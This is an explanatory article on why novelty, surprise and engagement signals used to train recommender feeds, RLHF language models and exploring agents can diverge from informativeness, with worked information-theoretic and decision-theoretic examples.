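# Novelty, Surprise and Engagement as Objectives, and When They Fail to Inform

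## What novelty, surprise, engagement and informativeness mean

Much software learns what to show, say or try next from a signal used as a proxy for good information. Recommender systems, which select and order items for each user of an online service, learn from clicks and viewing time. The language models behind chatbots learn partly from people's ratings of their answers. Exploring agents, which learn by trying actions in a game or simulated world, often get a reward for reaching something new or unexpected. Designers usually hope that software trained this way will find things that are true and worth knowing, but the signals measure something else, which only sometimes goes along with truth and usefulness.

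Suppose a social media feed can show one of two posts at the top of a user's screen. One reads "Sedatives found in city tap water" and is false. The other reads "Water off in Elm Street, Tuesday 9 to 12" and is accurate, and the user lives in Elm Street. The false post will probably get more clicks, angry replies and shares, so a program that ranks by expected clicks and shares will put it first, even if the code has no bugs.

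### The terms

Novelty is how rarely a user, an agent or the system as a whole has encountered something before. Surprise is a mismatch between what an observer expected and what happened. In *Novelty or Surprise?*, Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) distinguish the two, which people often treat as synonyms, by what each requires. Detecting novelty requires searching memory for an earlier encounter, while detecting surprise requires comparing a prediction with the outcome, without that search. Nearly every number plate on a motorway is new to the driver who reads it, but hardly any are surprising. A sister at the front door is familiar, but seeing her is very surprising if the family thinks she is in Canada. *Novelty is not surprise*, a 2021 study of people making sequences of choices, found that surprise changed how fast they learned, while novelty led them to explore.

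Surprise can be measured in more than one way. Surprisal measures how improbable an event was under the observer's prediction, while Bayesian surprise measures how much the event changed the observer's beliefs. Any particular deal from a well-shuffled pack is very improbable, but the player learns nothing about the pack from it, so it has high surprisal and no Bayesian surprise. Information gain is the Bayesian surprise an observer expects, on average, before seeing the outcome.

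An engagement signal is a recorded behaviour, such as a click, a reply or time spent, that a platform treats as evidence that somebody wanted the content. A cooking video that plays to the end counts as a full view even if the viewer has stopped watching to look for an ingredient.

Informativeness is how far a message or observation moves its receiver towards the truth about something that matters to them. It therefore depends on the receiver, so a platform change announced at a railway station is informative only to the passengers for that train. Informativeness also depends on whether beliefs move towards the truth, while surprise depends only on how far they move. The sedatives story could shift a reader's beliefs a long way, and so produce a lot of Bayesian surprise, while leaving the reader further from the truth.

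The Elm Street notice is close to the opposite. The water company posts something like it every month and hardly anyone clicks, but for one household it is the most valuable item of the day. The measures can also agree, as with a recall of a common brand of baby formula, which is new, unexpected, widely shared and worth knowing.

### How a signal steers the software

*Recommender Systems* (Castells and Jannach, 2023) gives the standard formulation of recommendation, in which a function f assigns a number, the utility, to each pair of a user u and an item i, and the program shows the user the items with the highest f(u, i). The formulation does not specify what utility is. Early systems predicted the star ratings people would give. Newer ones rely on observed behaviour, which is noisier because people do not always like what they buy. Most large social platforms mainly use predicted engagement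 as the utility, a practice known as engagement-based ranking.

X (2026), the social network once called Twitter, has published the structure of its For You feed. The software gathers candidate posts, drops duplicates and posts from blocked accounts, and passes the rest to a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. From the user's history the transformer predicts the probability of fifteen actions, from liking and replying to blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is then a weighted sum:

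score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

Unwelcome actions such as blocking and reporting carry negative weights. As an illustration with the two water posts, suppose the weights are 1 for a click, 5 for a reply, 5 for a repost and −20 for a report. If the probabilities of those actions are 10%, 3%, 2% and 0.2% for the false post about sedatives, it scores 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.31. That is about five times the score of the Elm Street notice, which gets 0.058 from probabilities of 3%, 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.01%. None of the fifteen predictions is about whether a post is true, although reports from annoyed readers may indirectly penalize some false posts.

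Reinforcement learning puts the signal in a different place. As Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, an agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many trials it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that makes the expected return as large as possible. The return is the sum of future rewards,

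G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.9, a delay of ten steps cuts a reward to about 35% of its value.

Learning from task rewards alone works badly when those rewards are rare. Imagine a game that gives a reward only after one exact sequence of twenty moves, with four possible moves at each step. Random play hits the sequence about once in a trillion attempts, and until it does the agent has nothing to learn from. An intrinsic reward, which the learning system computes for itself and adds to any task reward, gives the agent something to learn from in the meantime. Yuan distinguishes two common types. Novelty bonuses reward the agent for reaching states it has seldom visited, and shrink as visits accumulate. Prediction-error bonuses reward it for outcomes that its own model predicted badly. Their well-known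 weakness is the noisy-TV problem, in which the agent stays with a source of randomness that it can never learn to predict. An open-ended agent, one that chooses its own questions or goals and keeps producing new ones, may have to rely almost entirely on intrinsic rewards.

For language models the reward usually comes from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x and pick the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score r that accounts for the choices. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual formula:

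P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes algorithms that skip the reward model and learn directly from the comparisons. Companies also mix several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the company's considerations when choosing signals. Whatever the mixture, a comparison can only teach the model about differences the rater was able to notice. If a rater cannot tell a sound proof from a confident wrong one, the choice between them gives no information about soundness.

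### Why designers use these signals, and where they can mislead

Engagement signals are attractive mainly because they are easy to collect and arrive immediately. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan defines engagement as any score that depends only on a user's moment-to-moment actions, and notes that this gives the algorithm feedback on every post in the feed. Measuring whether a month of scrolling left someone better informed would require a test, which most people would not take.

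Platforms can ask simpler questions, such as whether a post was worth the reader's time. The answers are evidence of stated preferences (what people say they value), while clicks are evidence of revealed preferences (what their behaviour suggests they value). But surveys reach only a small fraction of users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) drew on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. One platform reported that its models' predictions of survey answers typically correlated at only about 0.2 with the actual answers.

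Engagement also tracks, at least partly, something people want. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% and 10% over three months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The ordinary feeds used many terms besides predicted engagement, so the difference can't be attributed to engagement prediction alone. Chatbot makers reason similarly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted a signal from users of Meta's assistant that was plentiful, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction, and they chose the heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of the assistant's messages receive one, but that is enough at Meta's scale. A rise of 10 percentage points in a new user's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down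 usually means something went wrong.

All this is reasonable evidence that the signals pick up satisfaction of some kind. It is weaker evidence for anything beyond that, because the Facebook and Meta cases used time spent or continued use as the measure, and neither shows whether anybody learned anything. Companies have commercial reasons to measure only usage. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, a report by an expert group on recommender systems, observes that product teams are rewarded for short-term gains in usage, and that investors reward companies that can deliver large audiences to advertisers.

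A proxy objective is a measurable signal that designers optimise in place of what they want. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click, and misleading thumbnails spread. When it switched to expected watch time, clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Facebook switched off many of its quality terms, chiefly those against clickbait and advertising farms, for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, as Cunningham and colleagues recount, they were less active than everyone else, so the first month's results would have misled even a firm that cared only about activity.

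These examples concern what a business wants from its users. Whether a rewarded item informs anyone depends on three further questions.

- **Was it learnable?** Some uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from ignorance and data can reduce it. The rest is aleatoric: it comes from randomness in the world, and no amount of data will remove it. Television static is endlessly unpredictable, and there is nothing in it to learn. One practical test is learning progress, the rate at which a model's prediction errors fall with experience.
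- **Was it true?** Clicks and hearts do not settle this. Sometimes a verifier can, meaning a procedure that checks whether an answer is correct, apart from how novel or pleasing it is. Mathematics has proof checkers. A breaking news story often has nothing comparable on the day it appears.
- **Was it of use to the person or agent that received it?** The bus timetable of a town the reader will never visit is learnable and true, and still a waste of the reader's evening.

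### What makes people curious

Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Curiosity*, describe how the psychologist Daniel Berlyne sorted curiosity along two dimensions. The first separates perceptual curiosity, which is a drive towards novel sights and sounds and fades with exposure, from epistemic curiosity, which is a drive for knowledge. The second separates specific curiosity, which seeks a particular piece of information, from diversive curiosity, a general appetite for stimulation of the kind that boredom brings on. A log of clicks may look the same for someone flicking through a feed in a queue, who is showing diversive curiosity, and someone trying to find out whether the tap water is safe, who has a specific, epistemic question.

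The economist George Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, explained curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that comes from noticing a gap in one's own knowledge. A little information makes people want more, and a lot satisfies them. Kidd and Hayden cite a 2009 trivia experiment consistent with this, in which participants were least curious when they had no idea of the answer or were sure of it, and most curious when they had a guess but weren't confident in it. Headline writers aim for this middle range. Nautilus' *Curiosity Depends on What You Already Know* (2016) gives a headline in Portuguese as an example of a gap too big to tempt an English reader, and "One Fact Is That Manatees Live in Florida" as one too small. Loewenstein also noted that satisfying curiosity tends to be disappointing. Readers click before they see what fills the gap, so clicks measure how well the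 headline made them curious, and we can learn little about the article from them.

Loewenstein's theory favours things people half know, while theories based on novelty favour things they do not know at all. Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, argue that both can be right, depending on the environment. They start from what curiosity ought to do for an agent that will later have to respond correctly to whatever it meets. Each item has a probability p of turning up again. The agent's confidence c, its chance of responding correctly, grows with the number of past exposures h, quickly at first and then more slowly: c = 1 − e^(−λh), where λ is how easy the item is to learn. The value of everything the agent knows is the sum of p × c over all items. An agent that wants to raise that value fastest should explore the item with the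 largest

curiosity = p × λ × e^(−λh)

which is the gain in value from a little more exposure.

If an item's past frequency doesn't predict its future frequency, p is on average the same for familiar and unfamiliar items. For equally learnable items, the expression is then largest at h = 0, so the agent should seek novelty. If instead the agent is more likely to meet again what it has met often, p rises in proportion to h, and the expression peaks at h = 1/λ, where confidence is about 63%. This corresponds to the half-known items in the trivia experiment. Dubey and Griffiths give the example of a San Francisco resident who has no reason to wonder about the weather in Kakamega, a town in Kenya, until they take a job there. They report that changing the relation between past and future encounters shifted people's curiosity as the model predicts.

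The model is simplified (every item has the same reward, and learning about one doesn't help with another), but it shows why novelty alone is a poor guide. Pure noise has a λ of about zero, so it produces no curiosity however new it looks. A fact the agent will never need has a p of zero, with the same result. The model defines confidence as the probability of a correct response, which can only rise with exposure. A reader who goes through ten posts about sedatives in the tap water also grows more confident, but the equation has no term for whether the posts are true.

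## Theory: when surprise and information separate

Dubey and Griffiths's model uses a single measure of confidence. Information theory and decision theory have separate formulas for how improbable an observation was, how far it moved someone's beliefs, how far that person could have expected it to move them, and how much it improved their decisions. An observation can score high on one of these and zero on another, as examples with coins and headlines show.

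### Randomness that no one can learn

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory in 1948, measured the information in a message by its improbability. An event to which the observer gave probability p has

surprisal = −log₂ p

in bits, so an outcome with probability 1/2 has 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 has 3. The average surprisal over all possible outcomes is the entropy H of the source. *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* (2026) gives "information content" as another name for surprisal. That name invites confusion, because an observer can take in any amount of surprisal and learn nothing.

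Bayesian surprise comes closer to measuring learning. Itti and Baldi (2005), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, start from an observer who holds several hypotheses M about the world, each with a prior probability P(M). Data D arrive, and Bayes' rule turns the priors into posteriors P(M | D). Then

Bayesian surprise = Σ P(M | D) × log₂ [P(M | D) / P(M)]

where the sum runs over the hypotheses. If the observer's beliefs stay put, the result is zero. Itti and Baldi named their unit of surprise the "wow", which corresponds to a doubling in the probability of a hypothesis.

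Itti and Baldi's formula explains why a deal from a shuffled pack is improbable but uninformative. Data that are equally improbable under every hypothesis don't favour any of them. If the probability is 0.001 under each of two hypotheses, for example, the data have about 10 bits of surprisal but leave the relative odds unchanged. In Itti and Baldi's work on video, randomly coloured pixels kept exciting every low-level feature detector, but their Bayesian surprise soon faded.

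Both formulas apply to an observation that has already happened. Someone choosing what to look at next needs a forecast, and in 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed comparing experiments by the information they could be expected to provide. With θ for the unknown quantity and X for the result, the modern form is

information gain = Σ p(x) × Bayesian surprise(x) = H(X) − H(X | θ)

*Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) explains that the two expressions are equal, and that both are the mutual information between θ and X, a standard measure of how strongly two variables depend on each other. All the probabilities come from the observer's own model of the world. The right-hand expression takes the unpredictability of the result and subtracts H(X | θ), the unpredictability that would remain if the observer already knew θ. The difference is the unpredictability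 that comes from not knowing θ.

If an observer knows that a coin is fair, every flip has 1 bit of surprisal, no matter how many came before. But knowing everything about the coin would still leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the next flip, so the information gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

Now take a coin that lands heads with probability either 0.9 or 0.1, and let the observer think the two equally likely. The first flip is again a 50–50 affair with 1 bit of surprisal. If it comes up heads, the probability that the coin favours heads rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the Bayesian surprise is

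0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

Tails would give the same figure by symmetry, so the information gain of the first flip is 0.53 bits. The other 0.47 bits are noise, the uncertainty about the flip that would remain even if the coin's bias were known. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* splits the surprisal of any single observation in the same way, into its Bayesian surprise and a term for the uncertainty that remains.

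The expected gain shrinks quickly. After one head, it is 0.21 bits for the second flip, and after two heads, it is only about 0.03 bits for the third. All the flips together can never yield more than 1 bit on average, because the observer began with only two possibilities. Total surprisal has no such limit, since each flip still averages 0.47 bits of surprisal even when the observer has identified the coin beyond reasonable doubt. An agent rewarded for surprisal would therefore keep flipping either coin indefinitely, and would prefer the fair one, from which it can learn nothing.

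Surprisal and information gain agree when H(X | θ) is the same for every option, because subtracting it doesn't change the ranking. The most informative measurement is then the one whose result is hardest to predict. Huan and colleagues note that statisticians use this shortcut and call it maximum entropy sampling. For example, if thermometers all have the same random error, it makes sense to put them where the temperature is most uncertain. The shortcut fails when some sources, such as television static, are noisier than others. Agents that can't compute these quantities often use learning progress as a practical estimate of information gain.

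### Belief change away from the truth

Bayesian surprise is never negative, even when an observation increases uncertainty. Suppose the first flip of the unknown coin is heads and the second is tails. The second flip has 0.74 bits of Bayesian surprise, more than the first, yet it returns the observer's belief from 0.9 to 0.5, where it started. Huan and colleagues note that data reduce uncertainty on average, but a particular result may increase it.

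To tell progress from regress, we need a measure that refers to the truth. The usual one is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the observer gave to whatever is in fact the case. The change in score is

log₂ (probability of the truth after / probability of the truth before)

and it is positive when beliefs move the right way.

Suppose a reader assigns probability 0.1 to the false claim that the city's tap water contains sedatives, and a headline raises this to 0.6. The Bayesian surprise is 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.9), or about 1.08 bits. But the reader's probability for the truth, that the water is clean, has fallen from 0.9 to 0.4, a loss of 1.17 bits. An accurate denial would have surprised the same reader much less.

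| Message | Probability given to the false claim | Bayesian surprise | Change in logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline | 0.10 → 0.60 | 1.08 bits | −1.17 bits |
| Accurate denial | 0.10 → 0.02 | 0.07 bits | +0.12 bits |
| Same denial, read after the headline | 0.60 → 0.22 | 0.44 bits | +0.97 bits |

A program that rewarded belief change would pick the headline, which scores nearly 15 times as high as the alternative. Showing the headline and then the denial would score even higher, at a total of 1.52 bits. The last row assumes the reader gives the denial the same weight as evidence in both cases. Even so, the reader ends at 0.22, which is 0.20 bits worse than if they had never opened the feed.

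The falsehood easily scores higher here because the reader was mostly right to begin with. A reader who gives the truth a probability of 0.9 can gain at most 0.15 bits by becoming certain of it, and moving towards the truth can't produce more Bayesian surprise than that either. So any message that gives this reader more than 0.15 bits of Bayesian surprise on this question must have moved them away from the truth. But for a reader who starts out badly mistaken, the biggest possible belief changes are corrections. Rewarding belief change therefore works worst with well-informed audiences.

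### When seeking information leads to the truth

None of this refutes Lindley, because information gain is an average, and under the right conditions that average points towards the truth. Huan and colleagues credit the argument to the statistician José Bernardo, who in 1979 treated inference as a decision about which probability distribution to report. If the scoring rule rewards honest reporting and depends only on the probability given to the truth, it has to be logarithmic, and the expected improvement in score then equals the information gain.

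If the unknown coin really does favour heads, the first flip is heads nine times in ten, and the observer's score improves by 0.85 bits. One time in ten it is tails, and the score drops by 2.32 bits. The average improvement is 0.53 bits, which is what the observer expected.

That agreement depends on the observer's model. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) write in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* that Bernardo's justification holds when the data come from the process the experimenter assumed. Otherwise, an experiment may look highly informative in planning but yield less information than expected. They add that information gain is especially fragile because its calculation uses the assumed process twice, first to predict the data and then to update beliefs from them.

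For a newspaper reader, the assumed process is a view of how often the outlet would print such a headline if the claim were true and how often if it were false. To raise the claim's probability from 0.1 to 0.6, the reader must think the headline 13.5 times as likely if the claim is true, for example 54% against 4%. With those rates, checking whether the outlet has run the story has an information gain of 0.12 bits. But suppose the outlet prints the story 54% of the time whether it is true or false, because it sells papers. If one such claim in ten is true, as the reader supposes, the reader still expects to gain 0.12 bits by checking but loses 0.44 bits on average.

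The false headline therefore breaks the condition that readers have a sound model of the source, and this is how dishonesty misleads them. If readers knew that the outlet printed such stories regardless of the facts, the headline would leave their belief at 0.1 and have no Bayesian surprise. Even a source that was reliably wrong would be useful to readers who knew that it was.

Evidence can also mislead when every item is genuine. Imagine that a program flips the heads-favouring coin twenty times, gets two tails, and shows the observer only those two. An observer who assumes that the flips weren't selected will be about 99% sure that the coin favours tails. Evidence therefore needs to come with an accurate account of how it was selected. This is a problem for any feed, because the formula for information gain averages over everything a source might produce, while a feed picks posts that already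 exist. A program that picks posts by how much they change readers' beliefs will tend to find the sources that readers trust too much. A research agent guided by Bayesian surprise is less prone to this problem, provided that it runs its own experiments and reports all of them.

One defence is to learn more cautiously. Abdulsamad and colleagues treat the design of an experiment as a game against an opponent who may distort the assumed process by a limited amount. The best reply is to raise the likelihood (the probability of the data under each hypothesis) to a power α between 0 and 1 before updating:

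posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^α

With α at 0.5, the headline raises our reader's belief only to 0.29, and the loss falls from 1.17 bits to 0.34. The gain from the accurate denial also falls, from 0.12 bits to 0.08. As α approaches zero, the observer stops learning from anything. The experimenter has to choose α before seeing the data, based on how far to trust the model, so the method limits the harm from a bad source without detecting which source is bad. Detecting that requires an outside check on the truth, which a verifier provides.

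### True facts that change no decision

Lindley's measure was for experiments whose purpose is "to gain knowledge about the world" and expressly not for reaching decisions. Ten years later, the decision analyst Ronald Howard took up the other purpose in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Howard argued that probabilities alone can't show how much an uncertainty matters to someone with a choice to make, because its importance also depends on the consequences. If u(a, θ) is how well action a turns out when the truth is θ, then

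value of information = Σ p(x) × maxₐ E[u(a, θ) | x] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

The first term is what the decision-maker expects to achieve by seeing x and then choosing the best action. The second is what they expect to achieve by choosing the best action without seeing x.

Suppose a household in Elm Street thinks a water outage on any given morning has a probability of 0.05. Filling some jugs the night before takes 1 unit of trouble, and a dry morning without them causes 10. Without notices, the best policy is to leave the jugs empty, which causes an average of 0.5 units of trouble a day. If the water company announces every outage in advance and never announces one falsely, the household fills its jugs only when it needs to, and the average falls to 0.05. The notices therefore save 0.45 units a day. An outage notice would change the beliefs of someone across town who held the same 0.05 belief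 about Elm Street by the same amount, 4.3 bits of Bayesian surprise, but that person would have no use for it.

By this test, the value of denying the sedatives story depends on what the reader already believes. Suppose bottled water costs 3 units and drinking the sedatives would do 10 units of harm, so buying bottles makes sense when the probability of sedatives in the tap water is above 0.3. A reader who has seen neither the story nor the denial puts that probability at 0.1 and drinks from the tap. The denial lowers it to 0.02, which is true and mildly informative but worthless to this reader, who would drink from the tap either way. A reader at 0.6 is buying bottles, and the same denial lowers their probability to 0.22, so they switch to the tap and save the 3 units. Much of a correction's value therefore goes to people who have already encountered the error.

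The value of information is never negative under Howard's formula, because a decision-maker can always ignore the result. This guarantee, again, holds only if the model is sound. The reader who trusted the headline spent 3 units on bottles and got nothing for them.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines the value of information for an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. It is how much more return an ideal learner can expect from its current position given what it has seen so far than given its initial beliefs. Watching television may teach an agent something, but that information has zero value if none of it helps the agent earn reward. Exploring a new part of a maze has value even if that part is empty, because the agent has less left to search.

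Whether exploring is worthwhile also depends on how much an agent values future rewards. Lidayan and colleagues describe a caterpillar that can eat a weed for a guaranteed 21 points or lose 5 points crawling to a nearby bush, which has a 10% chance of being the richer food source. With a discount factor γ close to 1, the crawl is worth the risk, because the caterpillar can stay if the bush is richer and go back if it isn't. With a low γ, the best policy is to stay and eat the weed.

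Utilities are hard to write down. A partial substitute is to name the quantity that matters and compute the information gain about that quantity alone. Huan and colleagues illustrate this with a single sensor in a square region where a substance is spreading from an unknown point and drifting towards one corner. The best place for the sensor is a little way from the centre of the square if the goal is to locate the source, but it is elsewhere if the goal is to predict the later concentration at a given spot, and it changes with the spot. A sensor placed to learn as much as possible about the source may therefore do poorly when the designer needs to predict the concentration.

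The measures deal with the three gaps as follows.

| Measure | Discounts noise that nobody can learn | Discounts falsehood | Discounts useless facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | No | No | No |
| Bayesian surprise | Yes | No | No |
| Information gain | Yes | On average, if the model of the source is sound | Only if the designer has named the quantity that matters |
| Change in logarithmic score | Yes | Yes, but someone must know the truth | Only if the designer has named the quantity that matters |
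| Value of information | Yes | On average, if the model of the source is sound | Yes |

### Which reward explores best

These formulas describe ideal observers. A real agent starts out ignorant, cares more about near rewards than distant ones and has to travel to what it wants to see, so a good measure of information may still be a poor guide to exploration. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) tested this in simulation. Its worlds had 100 states, arranged like locations in rooms and the corridors linking them. Some rooms were "sinks", easy to enter and hard to leave. Others were "sources", with many exits to distant places. In a third kind, the agent's moves sometimes had random results.

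The agents received no external reward. Each counted the outcomes of its actions, built a model of the world from the counts, and planned ahead to collect one type of intrinsic reward. Novelty was the negative logarithm of how often the agent had visited a state, and surprise was the surprisal of the latest transition between states. Information gain was the divergence between the agent's old and updated predictions of where an action leads. Itti and Baldi's formula instead compares beliefs about hypotheses, but both measures fall to zero once the agent has learned the probabilities. The three other rewards included a version of empowerment, which favours states that offer many controllable options.

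Gruaz and colleagues scored the agents on three aims: finding every state, building an accurate model, and spreading visits evenly so that no part of the environment goes unchecked for long. Across 135 kinds of environment, information gain was on average the best reward for finding states and for model accuracy, and novelty was best for even coverage. Empowerment did badly throughout, because an agent that has no data on a region estimates that it has no options there and stays in the regions it has already explored.

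The averages hide large differences between environments. Where sinks were common, novelty-seeking agents found new states fastest, while agents seeking surprise or information tried every action and kept falling back into the sink. In one set of environments, novelty was among the best rewards when the states lay in a line, but among the worst for discovery and accuracy when they branched like a tree. Novelty-seekers sometimes missed whole branches because they chose an action they knew led to a rarely visited state over one they had never tried. Agents had to visit a source room many times to learn where all its exits led, which suited information-seekers but deterred novelty-seekers.

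Mixing novelty and information gain nearly removed the problem. With equal weights, or with three quarters of the weight on information gain, agents came close to the best single reward on all three aims in almost every environment, and occasionally beat it. The results were similar when Gruaz and colleagues hid an outside reward in the world. Information-seekers were quickest to find a reward that had been there from the start, and quickest to reach one whose location they learned only after 2,000 steps. Novelty-seekers did best when the reward appeared late and unannounced. A mixture weighted towards information gain was again close to the best in all three situations.

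The conditions were favourable because the agents had perfect memories and Gruaz and colleagues tuned the randomness of the agents' choices separately for each combination of reward, aim and type of environment. More importantly, every observation was a true sample from the process that the agent was modelling. The study therefore tests how the rewards handle noise and, through the hidden reward, usefulness. It doesn't test how they handle false information, such as the false headline.

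A proxy can correlate well with the real goal and still lead to different behaviour when an agent pursues it. Gruaz and colleagues had an agent wander at random while it learned, and recorded what each reward would have been at every step. Surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87, but agents that pursued them behaved differently. Once they had learned enough, the surprise-seekers spent much of their time in the random room, while the information-seekers ran out of things to learn and drifted towards choosing their moves at random. Novelty-seekers spread themselves almost evenly over these worlds, but Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, point out that novelty, like surprise, can keep drawing an agent to randomness long after there is nothing left to learn from it.

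## Theory: when what people click separates from what they value

Unlike the agents in Gruaz and colleagues' simulations, which calculated their own rewards, a feed has to infer its reward from people's behaviour, on the assumption that people mostly choose what they value. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) distinguishes the preferences revealed by behaviour from "considered" ones, the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. The false headline about sedatives works on readers who lack information. But behaviour can be a poor guide to what people value even when everything in the feed is true, because users may lack self-control or may never see the items they would like best.

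### Users in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start from a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest would much rather have it out of reach. Their model splits a user into an impulsive system and a reflective one, and counts only the reflective system's preferences as what the user really wants. The user goes through a feed one item at a time:

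1. The reflective system decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if it expects the visit to be worthwhile on balance.
2. While the reflective system is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing.
3. After each item, the reflective system stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it.
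4. Each item appeals to the impulsive system with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. If the item appeals, the user goes straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective system takes over, and leaves if it has lost interest.

A session therefore has a wanted part, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and an unwanted part, which lasts p/(1 − p). Each wanted item brings a net gain of v − W, and each unwanted item a loss of W:

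average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose that W is 1, v is 3, q is 0.8 and p is 0. The user looks at 5 items per session on average and gets a net value of 10. The company can double the length of sessions by finding material that stays interesting for longer, which raises q to 0.9 and the net value to 20. It can also double the length with cliffhangers that raise p to 0.83, but then the user still wants only 5 items, scrolls through another 5 on impulse, and gets a net value of 5.

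| Feed | q | p | Average session | Average net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 items | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 items | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 items | 5 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.91 | 15 items | 0 |

If p rises any further, a visit is no longer worth the user's time and they stop opening the app. A company that raised p gradually would see sessions get longer until a heavy user suddenly quit "cold turkey".

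Moreishness isn't always bad for the user, because things that are hard to put down are often more enjoyable too. If v rose along with p, from 3 at p = 0 towards 4 at p = 1, the user's net value would climb to about 11.5 at p = 0.55 before it began to fall. Even without an impulsive system, engagement can rise while the user's net value falls. Stretching a short tutorial into a long series might raise q from 0.8 to 0.9 and lower v from 3 to 1.5. With p at 0, sessions would double to 10 items while their net value halved to 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the most engaging feed isn't the best one for the user, it is either more moreish than the best one or holds interest for longer with less valuable items.

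### What session lengths cannot reveal

A company that records only session lengths gets the same 10-item average whether the feed doubled the user's net value or the cliffhangers halved it. More experiments wouldn't reveal the difference, because both changes would look like successes. The platform in the model is trying to make its users happy, and it goes wrong only because it infers their happiness from their behaviour.

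The company could calculate p by asking users how long they had meant to stay. Users of the moreish feed meant to look at 5 items and looked at 10, and the difference equals p/(1 − p). The company could also ask people how satisfied they were with a session and compare the answers with the session's length. In the feed with q at 0.9 and p at 0, longer sessions are always better. In the moreish feed, satisfaction rises with length up to about 25 items and then declines. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the few survey answers a platform gets to find out where engagement data is trustworthy, and relying on it there.

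Return visits reveal more than session length because the reflective system decides whether to open the app. If a change lengthens sessions but fewer people come back, the feed has probably become more moreish. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) uses return visits to separate utility from engagement. Responses to design changes can also be informative. A suggested break gives the reflective system a chance to leave, so if many users go at that point, they were probably scrolling on impulse. Autoplay has the opposite effect, so if switching it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. These inferences depend on the designer's assumptions about how breaks and autoplay affect p, which the data alone can't confirm.

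Users can also try to retrain the feed by refusing tempting items. Shirali (2025) analyses what this requires in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*. Suppose a tempting video holds people four times as long as a useful one, and the user always accepts the useful one. An algorithm that maximises engagement then favours the useful video only if the user refuses the tempting one more than three times in four. Each refusal gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so refusing is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. Shirali finds that even a small amount of extra effort to signal disinterest, such as one more click, can greatly reduce how far ahead they need to look.

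### Tastes that the feed never tests

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models users who have no impulsive system and always pick the option they value most. In each round the recommender shows two items, and the user takes one or neither. Popular items have a base value of 1 for everyone. Niche items are worth a lot to a small share of users, the enthusiasts, and −1 to the rest, so that their average value is zero. If 5% of users are enthusiasts, they value niche items at 19. Random variation can lead the same user to choose differently from round to round. The recommender is given the share of enthusiasts but not their identities, and its only feedback is what each user takes. Its engagement score is the number of rounds in which the user takes an item.

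If the recommender shows two popular items, the user takes one 84.5% of the time. Replacing one of them with a niche item raises this engagement rate only modestly for an enthusiast, to almost 100%, but raises the value they get per round from about 1.9 to 19. For everyone else, the same swap lowers engagement to 75.5%. When enthusiasts are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement therefore never shows a niche item, so it never identifies the users who would have loved one.

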